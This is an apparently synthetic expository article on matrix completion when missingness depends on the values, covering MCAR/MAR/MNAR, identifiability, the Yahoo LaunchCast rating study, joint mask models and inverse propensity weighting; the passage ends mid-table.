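# Recovering a matrix, or a set of facts, when what gets observed depends on the values

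## What matrix completion assumes about the entries it cannot see

Matrix completion estimates the unknown entries of a table from the known ones. The table may hold listeners' ratings of songs, people's answers to a survey, or the distances between sensors in a field. The best-known example is the Netflix problem, which *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) uses as motivation. Each row is a user and each column is a film. Most users rate very few films, so the company has to estimate the missing ratings before it can recommend anything.

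Matrix completion assumes that a few underlying factors account for most of what is in a table. Most of the theory also assumes that chance alone determined which entries are known. Film ratings break this second assumption because people watch films they expect to enjoy and are more likely to rate films they have watched. When the values in a table influence which entries are observed, a standard method can be badly wrong, and its output may show no sign of the error.

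### Low rank

Without some further information the task is hopeless, because a blank could hold anything. A small table of star ratings shows what structure adds.

| | Song A | Song B | Song C | Song D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Cara | 3 | 3 | ? | ? |

Suppose two hidden traits, say a taste for rock and a taste for jazz, explain every rating. Then Cara's row must be a multiple *a* of Ana's row plus a multiple *b* of Ben's. Song A gives 5*a* + *b* = 3 and song B gives *a* + 5*b* = 3, so *a* and *b* are both one half, and the blanks must be 3 and 4.

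A table like this has low rank. Each entry is a sum over a few hidden traits, and each term multiplies the row's amount of a trait by the column's amount of the matching trait. The rank is the number of traits, here two. Candès and Recht count (2*n* − *r*)*r* free numbers in an *n* × *n* table of rank *r*, instead of *n*². For a thousand listeners, a thousand songs and ten traits, that is 19,900 numbers instead of a million.

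Candès and Recht proved that a small sample of entries is usually enough. If the sample holds at least a constant times *n*^1.2 *r* log *n* entries, and the rank is not too large, most rank-*r* tables can be recovered exactly with very high probability. The method finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm among all those that agree with the known entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, and it is used in place of the rank, which is too hard to minimise directly. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) brought the number of entries required close to the minimum. Any method needs on the order of *nr* log *n* entries for a random table, and the nuclear norm method succeeds with that number times some further logarithmic factors.

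Some low-rank tables cannot be recovered reliably from a random sample of their entries. A table of zeros with a single 1 in the corner has rank one, but an analyst who sees a random 90% of it will see only zeros one time in ten. The theorems therefore require the traits to be spread over many rows and columns. They also require at least one known entry in every row and column. If Cara had rated nothing, no method could place her between Ana and Ben.

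### The equal-chance assumption

The mask is the table of ones and zeros that records which entries are known, and an entry's propensity is the probability that it is observed. Candès and Recht drew the known positions uniformly at random. In the usual modern version, each entry is observed independently with the same propensity *p*.

This assumption makes it unlikely that any row or region has no observed entries. *Causal Matrix Completion* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2021) explains a second use. Most methods look for the low-rank table with the smallest average error on the observed entries. That average is an unbiased estimate of the error over the whole table if all propensities are equal, but otherwise it gives too much weight to the kinds of entries people tend to reveal.

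The arithmetic for Cara did not depend on why she skipped songs C and D. When a matrix has exactly low rank, there is no noise and the right entries are observed, those entries determine the missing ones whatever the reason for the gaps. Real ratings are noisy and only roughly low-rank, so the mask affects the estimates. Agarwal and colleagues simulated one set of true ratings under several masks. A popular algorithm called softImpute recovered the distribution of the ratings very well when every entry had the same chance of appearing. Under a mask that over-represented some ratings, its estimates were clearly biased, even after a standard correction, and the bias was much worse when some entries had no chance of appearing.

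*Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the literature has loosened, in steps, its assumption about which entries are observed. Early work assumed that the observed entries were a uniform sample. Some later work let the probability of observing an entry, its propensity, vary but fitted the matrix as before. Other work assumed that each propensity was a row's activity times a column's popularity. Relatively few methods let the pattern of observed entries depend flexibly on the matrix itself.

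### Three reasons for a gap

The vocabulary for missing data comes from statistics. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. His answer led to a three-category classification, which his later textbook with Roderick Little made standard. The 1976 paper does not use the name of the simplest category, "missing completely at random" (MCAR), as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* A textbook section, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, illustrates all three categories with a weighing scale.

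Entries are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of observing an entry doesn't depend on any value in the table. For example, some objects go unweighed because the scale's batteries run out.

Entries are missing at random (MAR) if their chance of being observed depends only on recorded information. For example, a scale might fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. The missing weights are MAR if someone recorded the surface each time and failures among objects on the same surface happen by chance.

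Entries are missing not at random (MNAR) if whether an entry is observed depends on unobserved values, often its own. For example, if a scale fails more often for heavy objects, the recorded weights are lighter on average than the full set, and an analyst would need the missing weights to detect this.

Writers on matrix completion use these names loosely. *Flexible Matrix Estimation with Side Information* (2026) uses "missing at random" to mean that every entry has the same propensity, which most statisticians would call MCAR. Agarwal and colleagues remark that many matrix papers use the name MNAR for both MAR and MNAR. They add that the papers that do go beyond MAR have mostly kept to a limited version of MNAR, in which each entry appears independently of the rest and with a probability above zero. "MNAR" in a matrix paper therefore often means little more than unequal propensities, which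 alone do not make gaps MNAR in Rubin's sense. For example, a song that a station plays every hour will collect more ratings than an obscure one, but if the station logs its airplay, and airplay explains the whole difference, the gaps are MAR.

### When an analyst can ignore the mask

The reason for caring about the boundary between MAR and MNAR is a short piece of algebra. Write *X* for the full table, split into its observed and missing parts, and *R* for the mask. Let θ describe the ratings (in a low-rank model, the hidden traits) and let φ describe the process that made the gaps. The likelihood is the probability of everything the analyst actually has, which is the observed entries together with the mask. To get it, one adds up over every possible way of filling the blanks. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, give the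 steps for a ratings table, which in slightly simplified form are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L(\theta,\phi) &= \int P(X_{obs},X_{mis}\mid\theta)\;P(R\mid X_{obs},X_{mis},\phi)\;dX_{mis}\\
&= P(R\mid X_{obs},\phi)\int P(X_{obs},X_{mis}\mid\theta)\;dX_{mis}\\
&= P(R\mid X_{obs},\phi)\;P(X_{obs}\mid\theta)
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line always holds. The middle line requires MAR, under which the probability of the mask does not vary with the missing values and can come out of the integral. Integrating the probability of the full table over its missing part then gives the probability of the observed part. Only this factor contains θ, so the θ that makes the observed entries most probable also maximizes the whole expression, and the analyst can ignore the mask. Under MNAR, the probability of the mask varies with the missing values and has to stay inside the integral, so the middle line does not follow.

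The parameters θ and φ must also be distinct, meaning that knowing one puts no restriction on the other. Rubin showed that MAR and distinctness together are enough for the mask to be ignorable, and that no weaker general conditions will always be enough. *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* (2004) sharpens the converse by showing that, for families of models that satisfy a technical richness condition called completeness, the mask is ignorable only if the gaps are MAR. There are exceptions outside those families.

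Statisticians also disagree about what MAR covers. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Seaman and colleagues describe an exchange of letters that came out of this disagreement. Heitjan called a hypothetical data set with no gaps MAR, and Diggle replied that it was not, because the chance of seeing a value had depended on the value. Rubin's definition is enough for finding the best-fitting θ. The stricter definition is safer for standard errors and confidence intervals, because they refer to samples that might have been drawn.

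Ignoring the mask in a likelihood is different from averaging the observed entries. If people tend to put heavy objects on the soft surface, the plain average of the recorded weights will be too low even though the gaps are MAR. The analyst has to average the weights for each surface separately, then combine those averages in the right proportions. An average or fit over the observed entries that ignores how they came to be observed is a naive estimate, and it is safe in general only under MCAR with equal propensities.

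### One listener, a hundred songs, two worlds

A hypothetical listener would give 5 stars to 20 songs out of 100 and 1 star to the other 80, so her true mean rating is 1.8. She rates each of the 5-star songs with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05. On average, the analyst sees 10 fives and 4 ones, with a mean of 54/14, or about 3.86.

The naive estimate is off by two stars on a five-star scale, and the usual check, mean squared error on held-back ratings, would not catch it. On ratings held back from the same listener, the naive guess of 3.86 has an error of about 3.3, while the correct guess of 1.8 has an error of about 7.5. Over all hundred songs, the errors are 6.8 for the naive guess and 2.6 for the correct one. Marlin and colleagues point out that when the observed ratings differ in distribution from the full table, the error on held-back ratings can be an arbitrarily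 poor estimate of the error over the full table.

The likelihood for this listener shows where the information went. Let *q* be the share of songs she loves. A blank has probability 0.5*q* + 0.95(1 − *q*), or 0.95 − 0.45*q*, since she skips half of the songs she loves and nearly all of the rest. With 10 fives, 4 ones and 86 blanks, the likelihood is proportional to

$$
q^{10}\,(1-q)^{4}\,(0.95-0.45\,q)^{86},
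$$

which peaks at exactly *q* = 0.20. The 86 blanks are evidence of dislike, and they pull the estimate down to the truth. Without the last factor, which is what ignoring the mask amounts to, the peak moves to 10/14, or about 0.71.

That calculation used the propensities 0.5 and 0.05, which the analyst doesn't know in practice. Another listener might love about 71 of the songs, dislike about 29, and rate each song with probability 0.14, whether she loves it or not.

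| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Songs worth 5 stars to her | 20 | about 71 |
| Songs worth 1 star to her | 80 | about 29 |
| Chance that she rates a loved song | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Chance that she rates a disliked song | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Expected fives on record | 10 | 10 |
| Expected ones on record | 4 | 4 |
| True mean rating | 1.8 | 3.86 |

The naive mean is right in the second world, where the gaps are MCAR, but badly wrong in the first, where they are MNAR. Yet the expected data are the same. If each song is an independent draw, then in both worlds it has a 10% chance of showing up as a five, a 4% chance of showing up as a one and an 86% chance of staying blank. With a million songs we could estimate those percentages very precisely, but that would not help us tell the two worlds apart.

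Any share of loved songs from 10% to 96% fits the observed ratings equally well, given suitable propensities. The true mean could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.84 based on the ratings alone, which is nearly the whole scale.

In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is a MAR model with exactly the same fit to the observed part. The two models generally disagree about the missing part. In a case this simple, we can construct the MAR counterpart by filling the blanks as though the missing values had the same distribution as the observed ones. For the first listener, this splits her 86 blanks in the ratio 10 to 4, adding about 61 loved songs and 25 disliked ones to those on record, which gives the second listener. Statisticians do test MAR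 against MNAR, but as Molenberghs and colleagues stress, the result depends on the particular MNAR model in the test, and that model can be checked only against the observed entries.

### Identifiability and positivity

A quantity is identifiable if the stated assumptions and the distribution of the observable data together determine its value, so that any two worlds that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution also have the same value. The listener's mean rating is not identifiable while her propensities are unknown.

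Some ambiguities are harmless. In the model of Chen and colleagues, rotating the axes of the hidden traits doesn't change the distribution of the data, so the data can't show which axis represents rock. This doesn't matter for filling in a table, because the predicted ratings stay the same. In the example of the hundred songs, however, the ambiguity affects the number the analyst wants.

Telling the two worlds apart requires information from outside these ratings. If the analyst knows the propensities, inverse propensity scoring divides 10 by 0.5 and 4 by 0.05 to recover the 20 loved and 80 disliked songs. If the listener agrees to rate ten songs chosen at random, about two fives would point to the first world and about seven to the second. Other listeners' ratings may also help, since low rank ties their rows to hers, but using them requires a further assumption. In *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*,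 Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026) let the mask depend on the hidden traits to any degree, provided that, once the traits are fixed, it carries no information about the average size of the leftover noise. They call this condition "fundamentally untestable" and rely on knowledge of the particular setting to defend it.

Positivity means that every entry has a nonzero chance of being observed. It holds in both of the listener's worlds, so it does not secure identifiability by itself, but losing it makes matters worse. Suppose that she never rates a song she does not love, and that the analyst knows this and also knows that she rates the songs she loves with probability 0.5. Ten recorded fives still imply 20 loved songs. But the analyst cannot tell whether she would give the other 80 one star or three, so the true mean could be 1.8 or 3.4. Reweighting cannot fix this, because there are no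 ratings of those songs to weight. The usual error bounds, which Agarwal and colleagues survey, grow as the smallest propensity in the table shrinks, and at zero they guarantee nothing. Where whole blocks of a table have zero propensity, as happens in economic panel data, any recovery has to rely on the table's structure.

Anyone filling in such a table, whether it holds song ratings, medical tests or checked facts, therefore needs to know three things before choosing an algorithm: what determined the mask, whether positivity holds or some entries could never have been seen, and what outside information the repair uses, since the observed entries cannot supply it.

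## Yahoo radio listeners and the songs they chose to rate

Ratings of ten random songs would have shown which of the two cases applied to the hypothetical listener. In 2006 Marlin and colleagues collected such ratings from real listeners. They worked with LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, where people could give the current song one to five stars and so influence what the station played next. Between 22 August and 12 September, users in the United States could join the study by clicking a link in the player, and 35,786 contributed data. Most of the results concern 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the songs in the study.

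In the first part, people answered a questionnaire about how often they choose to rate a song they hear, depending on what they think of it.

| Opinion of the song | Never rate it | Very rarely | Rarely | Often | Very often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 6.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 77.6% |
| Dislike | 4.7% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 64.2% |
| Neutral | 2.3% | 9.5% | 24.9% | 26.8% | 36.5% |
| Like | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 25.3% | 72.6% |
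| Love | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 93.9% |

Nearly all listeners said they very often rate songs they love, but only about a third said the same of songs they feel neutral about. When asked directly, 64.85% said their preferences affect whether they rate a song. The missing at random (MAR) assumption rules out such an effect for unrecorded opinions.

The station's design probably explains part of the dip in the middle. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues point out in *Recommender Systems* that rating was a listener's only control over the choice of songs. Listeners had a reason to rate songs they wanted to hear again or never wanted to hear again, but little reason to rate others. A service with different controls could well produce a different pattern.

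### Ten songs by lottery

After the questionnaire, each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. The page gave each song's artist, title and a thirty-second clip. The researchers had drawn the 1,000 songs at random from those with at least 500 ratings on LaunchCast, so the results do not cover obscure music. For comparison, they took the ratings the same people had already volunteered for those 1,000 songs.

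Fours and fives were many times rarer among ratings of the random songs than among the volunteered ratings. The researchers also compared the two distributions song by song, using a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The median over the songs was 0.875 bits, about the same as the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 15% of the time.

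In about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song both in the survey and while listening to the radio, and the two ratings agreed well. This suggests that people don't simply score songs more harshly in a survey.

Marlin and colleagues caution that the difference between the distributions does not prove that the missing ratings are MNAR. Suppose the station chose songs purely from the ratings a listener had already entered, and she rated everything it played. She would mostly rate songs she likes, so her average rating would be well above her average for random songs. But the missing ratings would still be MAR, because the mask would depend only on recorded ratings. A model that captured how her tastes are related could ignore the mask, though a simple tally of her ratings would be biased. Marlin (2008), in *Missing Data Problems in Machine Learning*, shows more generally that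 too simple a data model can give biased results even under MAR. The case against MAR therefore depends on the ratings and the questionnaire together, which the researchers call compelling. The questionnaire is especially important because listeners reported that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

 

### A test set with the same bias

For the hypothetical listener, held-back ratings made the naive estimate look better than the correct one. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which only five-star ratings are recorded. Any standard model will learn to predict five stars for everything, and its error on the held-back ratings will be zero because they are all fives too. If every unrated item deserves one star, the same model has the worst possible error on the items that matter. Comparing the training and test data cannot reveal the bias because both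 share it.

The problem also affects the choice between models. In *Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2005), Marlin, Roweis and Zemel simulated a complete table of 5,000 users' ratings of 100 items, and made high ratings increasingly likely to be observed. Of the three models they fitted, the one that ignored which ratings were observed had the lowest error on the observed ratings but the highest error over the whole table.

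The same paper proposed a two-stage survey as a solution. People would first rate any items they chose, which would supply the training data, and then rate items selected for them at random, which would supply the test data. The error on the test data is an unbiased estimate of the error over the full table. Music suits this design better than film because a participant who doesn't know a song can listen to a clip.

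The LaunchCast study carried out this plan, and Yahoo released a version of the data, usually called Yahoo R3, to researchers. It covers 1,000 songs and 15,400 listeners, 5,400 of whom took part in the survey. It contains 311,704 volunteered ratings, about 2% of the table, and 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. Later work on propensity weighting also uses this dataset.

### Modelling the ratings and the mask together

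A random test set only measures the bias. To correct for it, Marlin and colleagues added the mask to the likelihood, using one model for the ratings and another for which ratings are observed.

Their model of the ratings is a multinomial mixture, which assumes that listeners fall into *K* groups, with a share π*_z* of listeners in group *z*. A listener in group *z* would give song *m* a rating of *v* stars with probability β*_zmv*, independently of her other ratings. Listeners in the same group therefore have the same expected ratings, so the table of expected ratings has rank at most *K*.

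Their model of the mask is CPT-v, short for a conditional probability table indexed by the rating value *v*. Each of the five values has its own chance μ*_v* of being reported, as if it had its own biased coin. A listener who would give a song four stars tosses the four-star coin, and her rating is recorded if it lands heads. The hypothetical listener in the previous section followed a two-coin version, with chances of 0.5 and 0.05.

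For one listener, the probability of her recorded ratings *x* together with her blanks is

$$
\sum_{z=1}^{K}\pi_z\;\prod_{m\ \text{rated}}\mu_{x_m}\,\beta_{z m x_m}\;\prod_{m\ \text{blank}}\;\sum_{v=1}^{5}(1-\mu_v)\,\beta_{z m v}.
$$

A rated song contributes the chance that she holds that opinion and reports it. A blank contributes the chance that she holds some opinion and doesn't report it, summed over the five possible ratings. Because the coin flips are independent, the computer can handle each blank separately, without listing every way to fill the row.

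The researchers fitted the model with expectation maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps from a starting guess:

1. Given the current parameters, work out how likely each listener is to belong to each group, and how likely each blank is to hide each rating.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimate the parameters. The new μ₅, for example, is the number of recorded fives divided by the recorded fives plus the expected number of hidden ones, apart from a small adjustment for the prior.

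Suppose a group would love a song with probability 0.2 and dislike it with probability 0.8, and that the chances of reporting a rating are again 0.5 for a loved song and 0.05 for a disliked one. A blank then has weight 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of being a loved song and 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of being a disliked one, so the first step would count it as 12% of a five and 88% of a one. A model that ignored the mask would keep the original 20% and 80%.

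### What the random songs revealed

For the main experiment, Marlin and colleagues trained on about 218,000 volunteered ratings from 10,000 listeners and tested on 50,000 ratings of random songs. They first set aside 400 other survey participants to estimate how likely a listener was to volunteer a rating for a song, given the number of stars she would give it. For each star value, they divided the share of the table holding a volunteered rating of that value by the share of random songs that received it. The results, from one star to five, were 0.014, 0.011, 0.027, 0.063 and 0.225. Listeners were therefore about sixteen times as likely to volunteer a rating for a song they would give five stars as for one they would give one star.

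The five estimates can be consistent with the questionnaire, where most people said they very often rate songs they hate. The questionnaire covered songs people hear, while the estimates also reflect whether the station ever played the song, and listeners could steer the station away from music they disliked.

With the five chances fixed at these values, the joint model's lowest average error on the random songs was 0.7148 stars, using ten groups. The lowest error for the same mixture without a model of the mask was 1.2126 stars, so modeling the mask cut the error by about 41%. Adding groups to the plain mixture improved its fit to the volunteered ratings but made its predictions for the random songs slightly worse.

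The researchers then let EM learn the five chances along with everything else, using a prior centred on the estimates from the 400 listeners. The joint model still clearly beat the plain mixture, but its result was far from 0.7148. It settled on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two. Even the strongest prior did not prevent this. It had the weight of 100,000 imaginary ratings for each value, which is small compared with the nearly ten million blanks in the table.

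### Why the chances of reporting are hard to learn

In principle, volunteered ratings can determine the five chances. Marlin proved this for CPT-v under certain conditions, and a two-value example shows the idea. Suppose that 10% of listeners have a recorded five for song A and 4% have a recorded one, while the figures for song B are 30% and 2%. Dividing each figure by its chance of being reported gives the true share of listeners with that opinion, and the true shares for each song must add up to one:

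$$
\frac{0.10}{\mu_5}+\frac{0.04}{\mu_1}=1,\qquad \frac{0.30}{\mu_5}+\frac{0.02}{\mu_1}=1.
$$

The first equation alone has many solutions, which is why the single listener's record was consistent with so many possibilities. The two equations together have only one solution, μ₅ = 0.5 and μ₁ = 0.05. With five rating values, five songs with sufficiently different distributions are enough for a unique solution.

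The second equation is useful only because the same coins apply to both songs. Suppose instead that the station plays song B half as often, so its recorded figures fall to 15% and 1%. The equations still have a plausible-looking solution, μ₅ = 1/6 and μ₁ = 0.1, but it implies that 60% of listeners love song A when the truth is 20%. Marlin notes that with real data the solutions may not even be valid probabilities, and that small errors in the recorded shares can change them greatly when the songs' distributions are similar.

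CPT-v had already failed in a similar way in the 2005 simulations. When some items were far more likely to be rated than others, regardless of what people thought of them, it attributed essentially all the missing ratings to the lowest value. It also reached uninformative solutions on EachMovie, a dataset of real film ratings with a few blockbusters that almost everyone had rated.

### Better models and the question of ranking

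*Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) introduced a more flexible mask model called Logit-vd. It adds an effect for the rating value to an effect for the song and turns the sum into the probability that the song is rated, so a heavily promoted song can collect more ratings at every value. Marlin's thesis gives exact errors for these models on both kinds of test song, which are converted to stars here.

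| Model | Error on random songs | Error on songs listeners chose |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, mask ignored | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Mixture with CPT-v | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Mixture with Logit-vd | 0.81 | 1.12 |
| Mixture with CPT-v, chances estimated from random ratings | 0.71 | 1.13 |

The models rank in opposite orders in the two columns. A company that tested only on volunteered ratings would have picked the model that did worst on random songs. But the conflict is avoidable. Marlin also trained a small neural network, a type of restricted Boltzmann machine, on volunteered ratings plus some random ones, with separate adjustments for songs that listeners had and had not chosen. Its errors were 0.73 on random songs and 0.88 on chosen ones.

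Recommendation depends more on the order of the songs than on the exact number of stars. Marlin and Zemel therefore scored each model's ranking of a listener's ten random songs with a measure called NDCG, which rewards putting the best songs near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. Both models of the mask scored slightly higher than the plain mixture. In the thesis, the scores were 0.816 for the plain mixture, 0.835 with CPT-v and 0.840 with Logit-vd. Much of the improvement in predicted stars may therefore have come from lowering all the predictions together, which leaves the order unchanged. However, most random songs got low ratings, so the ranking test may mainly measure how well a model sorts songs that a listener doesn't much like.

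Hernández-Lobato, Houlsby and Ghahramani (2014), in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data*, replaced both halves of the model with low-rank ones. Hidden traits of listeners and songs generate a score, and cut-off points for each song convert the score into a star rating. A second set of traits generates the mask, along with terms that let the effect of a rating's value differ between listeners and between songs, so the model can represent one person who rates favourites and another who mostly rates songs they dislike. They first fitted each half separately, then refined each in turn using the other's predictions.

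They scored the models by the average logarithm of the probability given to the true rating, so values closer to zero are better. Giving all five ratings equal probability would score −1.609. The results on the Yahoo data were:

| Model | Songs listeners chose | Random songs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint low-rank model | −1.172 | −1.578 |
| Same model, mask ignored | −1.204 | −1.566 |
| Mixture with CPT-v | −1.399 | −1.277 |
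| Mixture, mask ignored | −1.278 | −1.558 |
| Constant forecast from the test set's own frequencies | −1.551 | −1.227 |

The joint low-rank model did best on volunteered ratings, both here and on four other real data sets. On the random songs, it did slightly worse than the version that ignored the mask and barely better than giving every rating equal probability. The much cruder CPT-v did far better on those songs.

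CPT-v's success depended on the dataset. In one of the simulations by Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, half of the users tended to rate films they liked and the other half films they disliked, so no single set of five observation probabilities, one for each rating value, could describe everyone. CPT-v scored −2.335 on the unobserved ratings, worse than the −1.531 scored by the same mixture with the mask ignored. A wrong model of selection can therefore give worse predictions than no model of selection, and a flexible one can still fail on real data. Joint modelling needs the models of the ratings and of selection to both be close to the truth, which is hard to judge from volunteered ratings.

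The constant forecast did better than all the models on Yahoo's random songs, even though it made the same prediction for every listener and song. Its advantage came from using the frequency of each rating when listeners don't choose the songs, which an analyst can estimate from a fairly small random sample.

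## An online coat shop and weighting by the chance of being observed

A small random sample can also help correct the volunteered ratings. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, did this without modelling the blanks. They gave more weight to the kinds of rating that people seldom volunteer and less to the kinds they volunteer often. They tried the method on the LaunchCast ratings and on a new data set they collected from people shopping for a coat in a mock online store.

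The paper's title refers to medical research. A doctor who gives a patient one drug never learns how the patient would have done on another, and a film service learns only what people think of the films they rated. The recorded outcomes are also a biased selection, since doctors prescribe drugs to the patients they expect to benefit and people watch films they expect to like. Medical statisticians correct for this bias using the probability that each patient receives the treatment, and Schnabel and colleagues applied the same correction to ratings.

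They distinguish a company whose software chooses advertisements at random, with probabilities the company has set, from a streaming service whose users pick their own films. The company knows every propensity, while the streaming service has to estimate them. The theory is simplest when the propensities are known.

### Dividing by the propensity

Let *N* be the number of entries in the table and let δ*_ui* be the quantity to average for user *u* and item *i*. This could be the rating itself, or the squared error of a prediction. Let *R_ui* be 1 if the analyst has the rating and 0 if not, and let *p_ui* be its propensity. The inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate of the average over the whole table is

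$$
\hat{E}_{IPS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\frac{R_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}}{p_{ui}}.
$$

Blanks contribute zero, so the analyst can calculate this from the observed entries alone. To see why it works, hold the true ratings fixed and average over the random process that produces the mask:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{E}_{IPS}\big]&=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{ui}]\,\delta_{ui}}{p_{ui}}\\
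&=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\frac{p_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}}{p_{ui}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\delta_{ui}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows because *R_ui* equals 1 with probability *p_ui*. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws of the mask. The proof requires positivity, since a rating with zero propensity could never enter the sum. The entries don't have to appear independently of one another, and a propensity can depend on the rating itself, so the method works under MNAR as long as the analyst knows the propensities.

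The hypothetical listener with a hundred songs rated her 5-star songs with probability 0.5 and her 1-star songs with probability 0.05, which left 10 fives and 4 ones on record. The IPS estimate of her mean rating is

$$
\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{10\times 5}{0.5}+\frac{4\times 1}{0.05}\right)=\frac{100+80}{100}=1.8,
$$

which is the true value. Each recorded five stands for two songs and each recorded one stands for twenty.

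The same weights also correct the test that misled the analyst earlier. On volunteered ratings, the naive guess of 3.86 looked better than the correct guess of 1.8. Weighting the squared errors on the 14 ratings gives 6.8 for the naive guess and 2.6 for the correct one, the same as their errors over all hundred songs.

The estimator is much older than recommender systems. *Recommendations as treatments* (2021), an overview for a general audience by Joachims, London and colleagues, traces it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Two of the three people who reviewed the 2016 paper for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published it, doubted how much of it was new. Schnabel and colleagues said that, as far as they knew, nobody had used propensities for matrix completion before.

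### What wrong propensities do

An analyst who has to estimate the propensities divides by some *p̂_ui* instead of *p_ui*. The two no longer cancel in the proof, and the gap between the truth and the average estimate is

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\delta_{ui}-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{E}_{IPS}\big]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\delta_{ui}\left(1-\frac{p_{ui}}{\hat{p}_{ui}}\right).
$$

Underestimating a propensity biases the estimated mean more than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose the true probability that the listener rates a 1-star song is 0.05. If the analyst assumes 0.1, each recorded 1-star rating stands for ten songs instead of twenty, and the estimated mean averages 1.4, which is 0.4 too low. If the analyst assumes 0.025, the estimate averages 2.6, which is 0.8 too high.

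Giving every song the same propensity of 0.14 produces an average of 3.86, the naive estimate. Ignoring the mask is therefore equivalent to assuming equal propensities, which is usually a poor assumption. Schnabel and colleagues argue from this that estimated propensities can be useful without being accurate, because they only have to be better than equal ones. In practice it can be hard to tell whether they are, because the formula contains the true propensities.

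### The price of small propensities

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one occasion. If the entries appear independently, the variance of the IPS estimate is

$$
\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,i}\delta_{ui}^2\,\frac{1-p_{ui}}{p_{ui}},
$$

which grows without limit as propensities approach zero. For the listener's mean rating, the standard deviation is about 0.45 stars, and three quarters of the variance comes from the songs she dislikes.

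Now suppose she rates the songs she dislikes with probability 0.005. About two times in three, her record will contain no one-star ratings, and the estimate will then average 1.0. Each one-star rating that does appear stands for 200 songs and adds two stars to the estimated mean. The average over many records is still 1.8, but the standard deviation is almost 1.3 stars, so the estimate from a single record is nearly useless.

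Schnabel and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error, which uneven propensities can widen. Apart from a factor for the confidence level, the bound's width is 1/*N* times the square root of the sum of (δ*_ui*/*p_ui*)². The listener rates 14 songs on average whether her propensities are a mix of 0.5 and 0.05 or all 0.14. But if δ is the same for every song, the bound is 2.5 times as wide with the mixed propensities as with the uniform ones.

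One common remedy is to divide by the total weight of the observed entries instead of by *N*. This gives the self-normalized estimate, or SNIPS:

$$
\hat{E}_{SNIPS}=\frac{\sum_{u,i}R_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}/p_{ui}}{\sum_{u,i}R_{ui}/p_{ui}}.
$$

The denominator equals *N* on average. In the listener's case it is 20 + 80 = 100, so SNIPS also gives 1.8. SNIPS is a weighted average of the observed values, so unlike IPS, it cannot fall outside their range. It also depends only on the ratios between propensities, so an analyst who knows that the listener is ten times as likely to rate a song she loves as one she doesn't can use SNIPS without knowing the propensities themselves.

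SNIPS often has a lower variance than IPS, but it is biased, though the bias is small in large samples. With very few ratings, both can be far off. If the listener left ten ratings of 5 and one rating of 1, IPS would give 1.2 and SNIPS would give 3.0.

Another remedy, clipping, raises any propensity below some threshold to that threshold. This deliberately overestimates small propensities, which does less damage than underestimating them. With a threshold of 0.1, the listener's mean is too low by 0.4 on average, as before, but the standard deviation drops from 0.45 to 0.30. The typical error, which combines the two, rises from 0.45 to 0.50. A threshold of 0.06 reduces it to 0.42. The best threshold depends on the true propensities and ratings, so in real data the analyst has to guess or tune it. A later section describes doubly robust estimates, which combine the weights with predictions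 of the missing errors.

### A test with a known answer

Schnabel and colleagues needed a complete table of ratings to compare the estimates with the truth. They started with MovieLens 100K, which holds about 100,000 ratings that 943 users chose to give to 1,682 films, and filled in the blanks by ordinary matrix factorization. This gave almost every film an unrealistically high rating, so they kept the ranking of the entries but reassigned the stars to match a more realistic distribution from Marlin and Zemel's work on the Yahoo data.

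They then hid about 95% of the table. Fours and fives had the same chance of staying visible, threes had a quarter of that chance, twos a sixteenth and ones a sixty-fourth. With these settings, the visible ratings had roughly the same distribution as those in the real MovieLens data.

Two of the five sets of predictions evaluated were copies of the true ratings with some entries changed to fives. In one set the changed entries had been ones, so each mistake was off by four stars, and in the other the same number of fours were changed, so each mistake was off by one star. The table gives the average absolute error in stars, with each estimate averaged over 50 random masks.

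| | Ones changed to fives | Fours changed to fives |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Naive estimate | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| IPS estimate | 0.102 | 0.026 |

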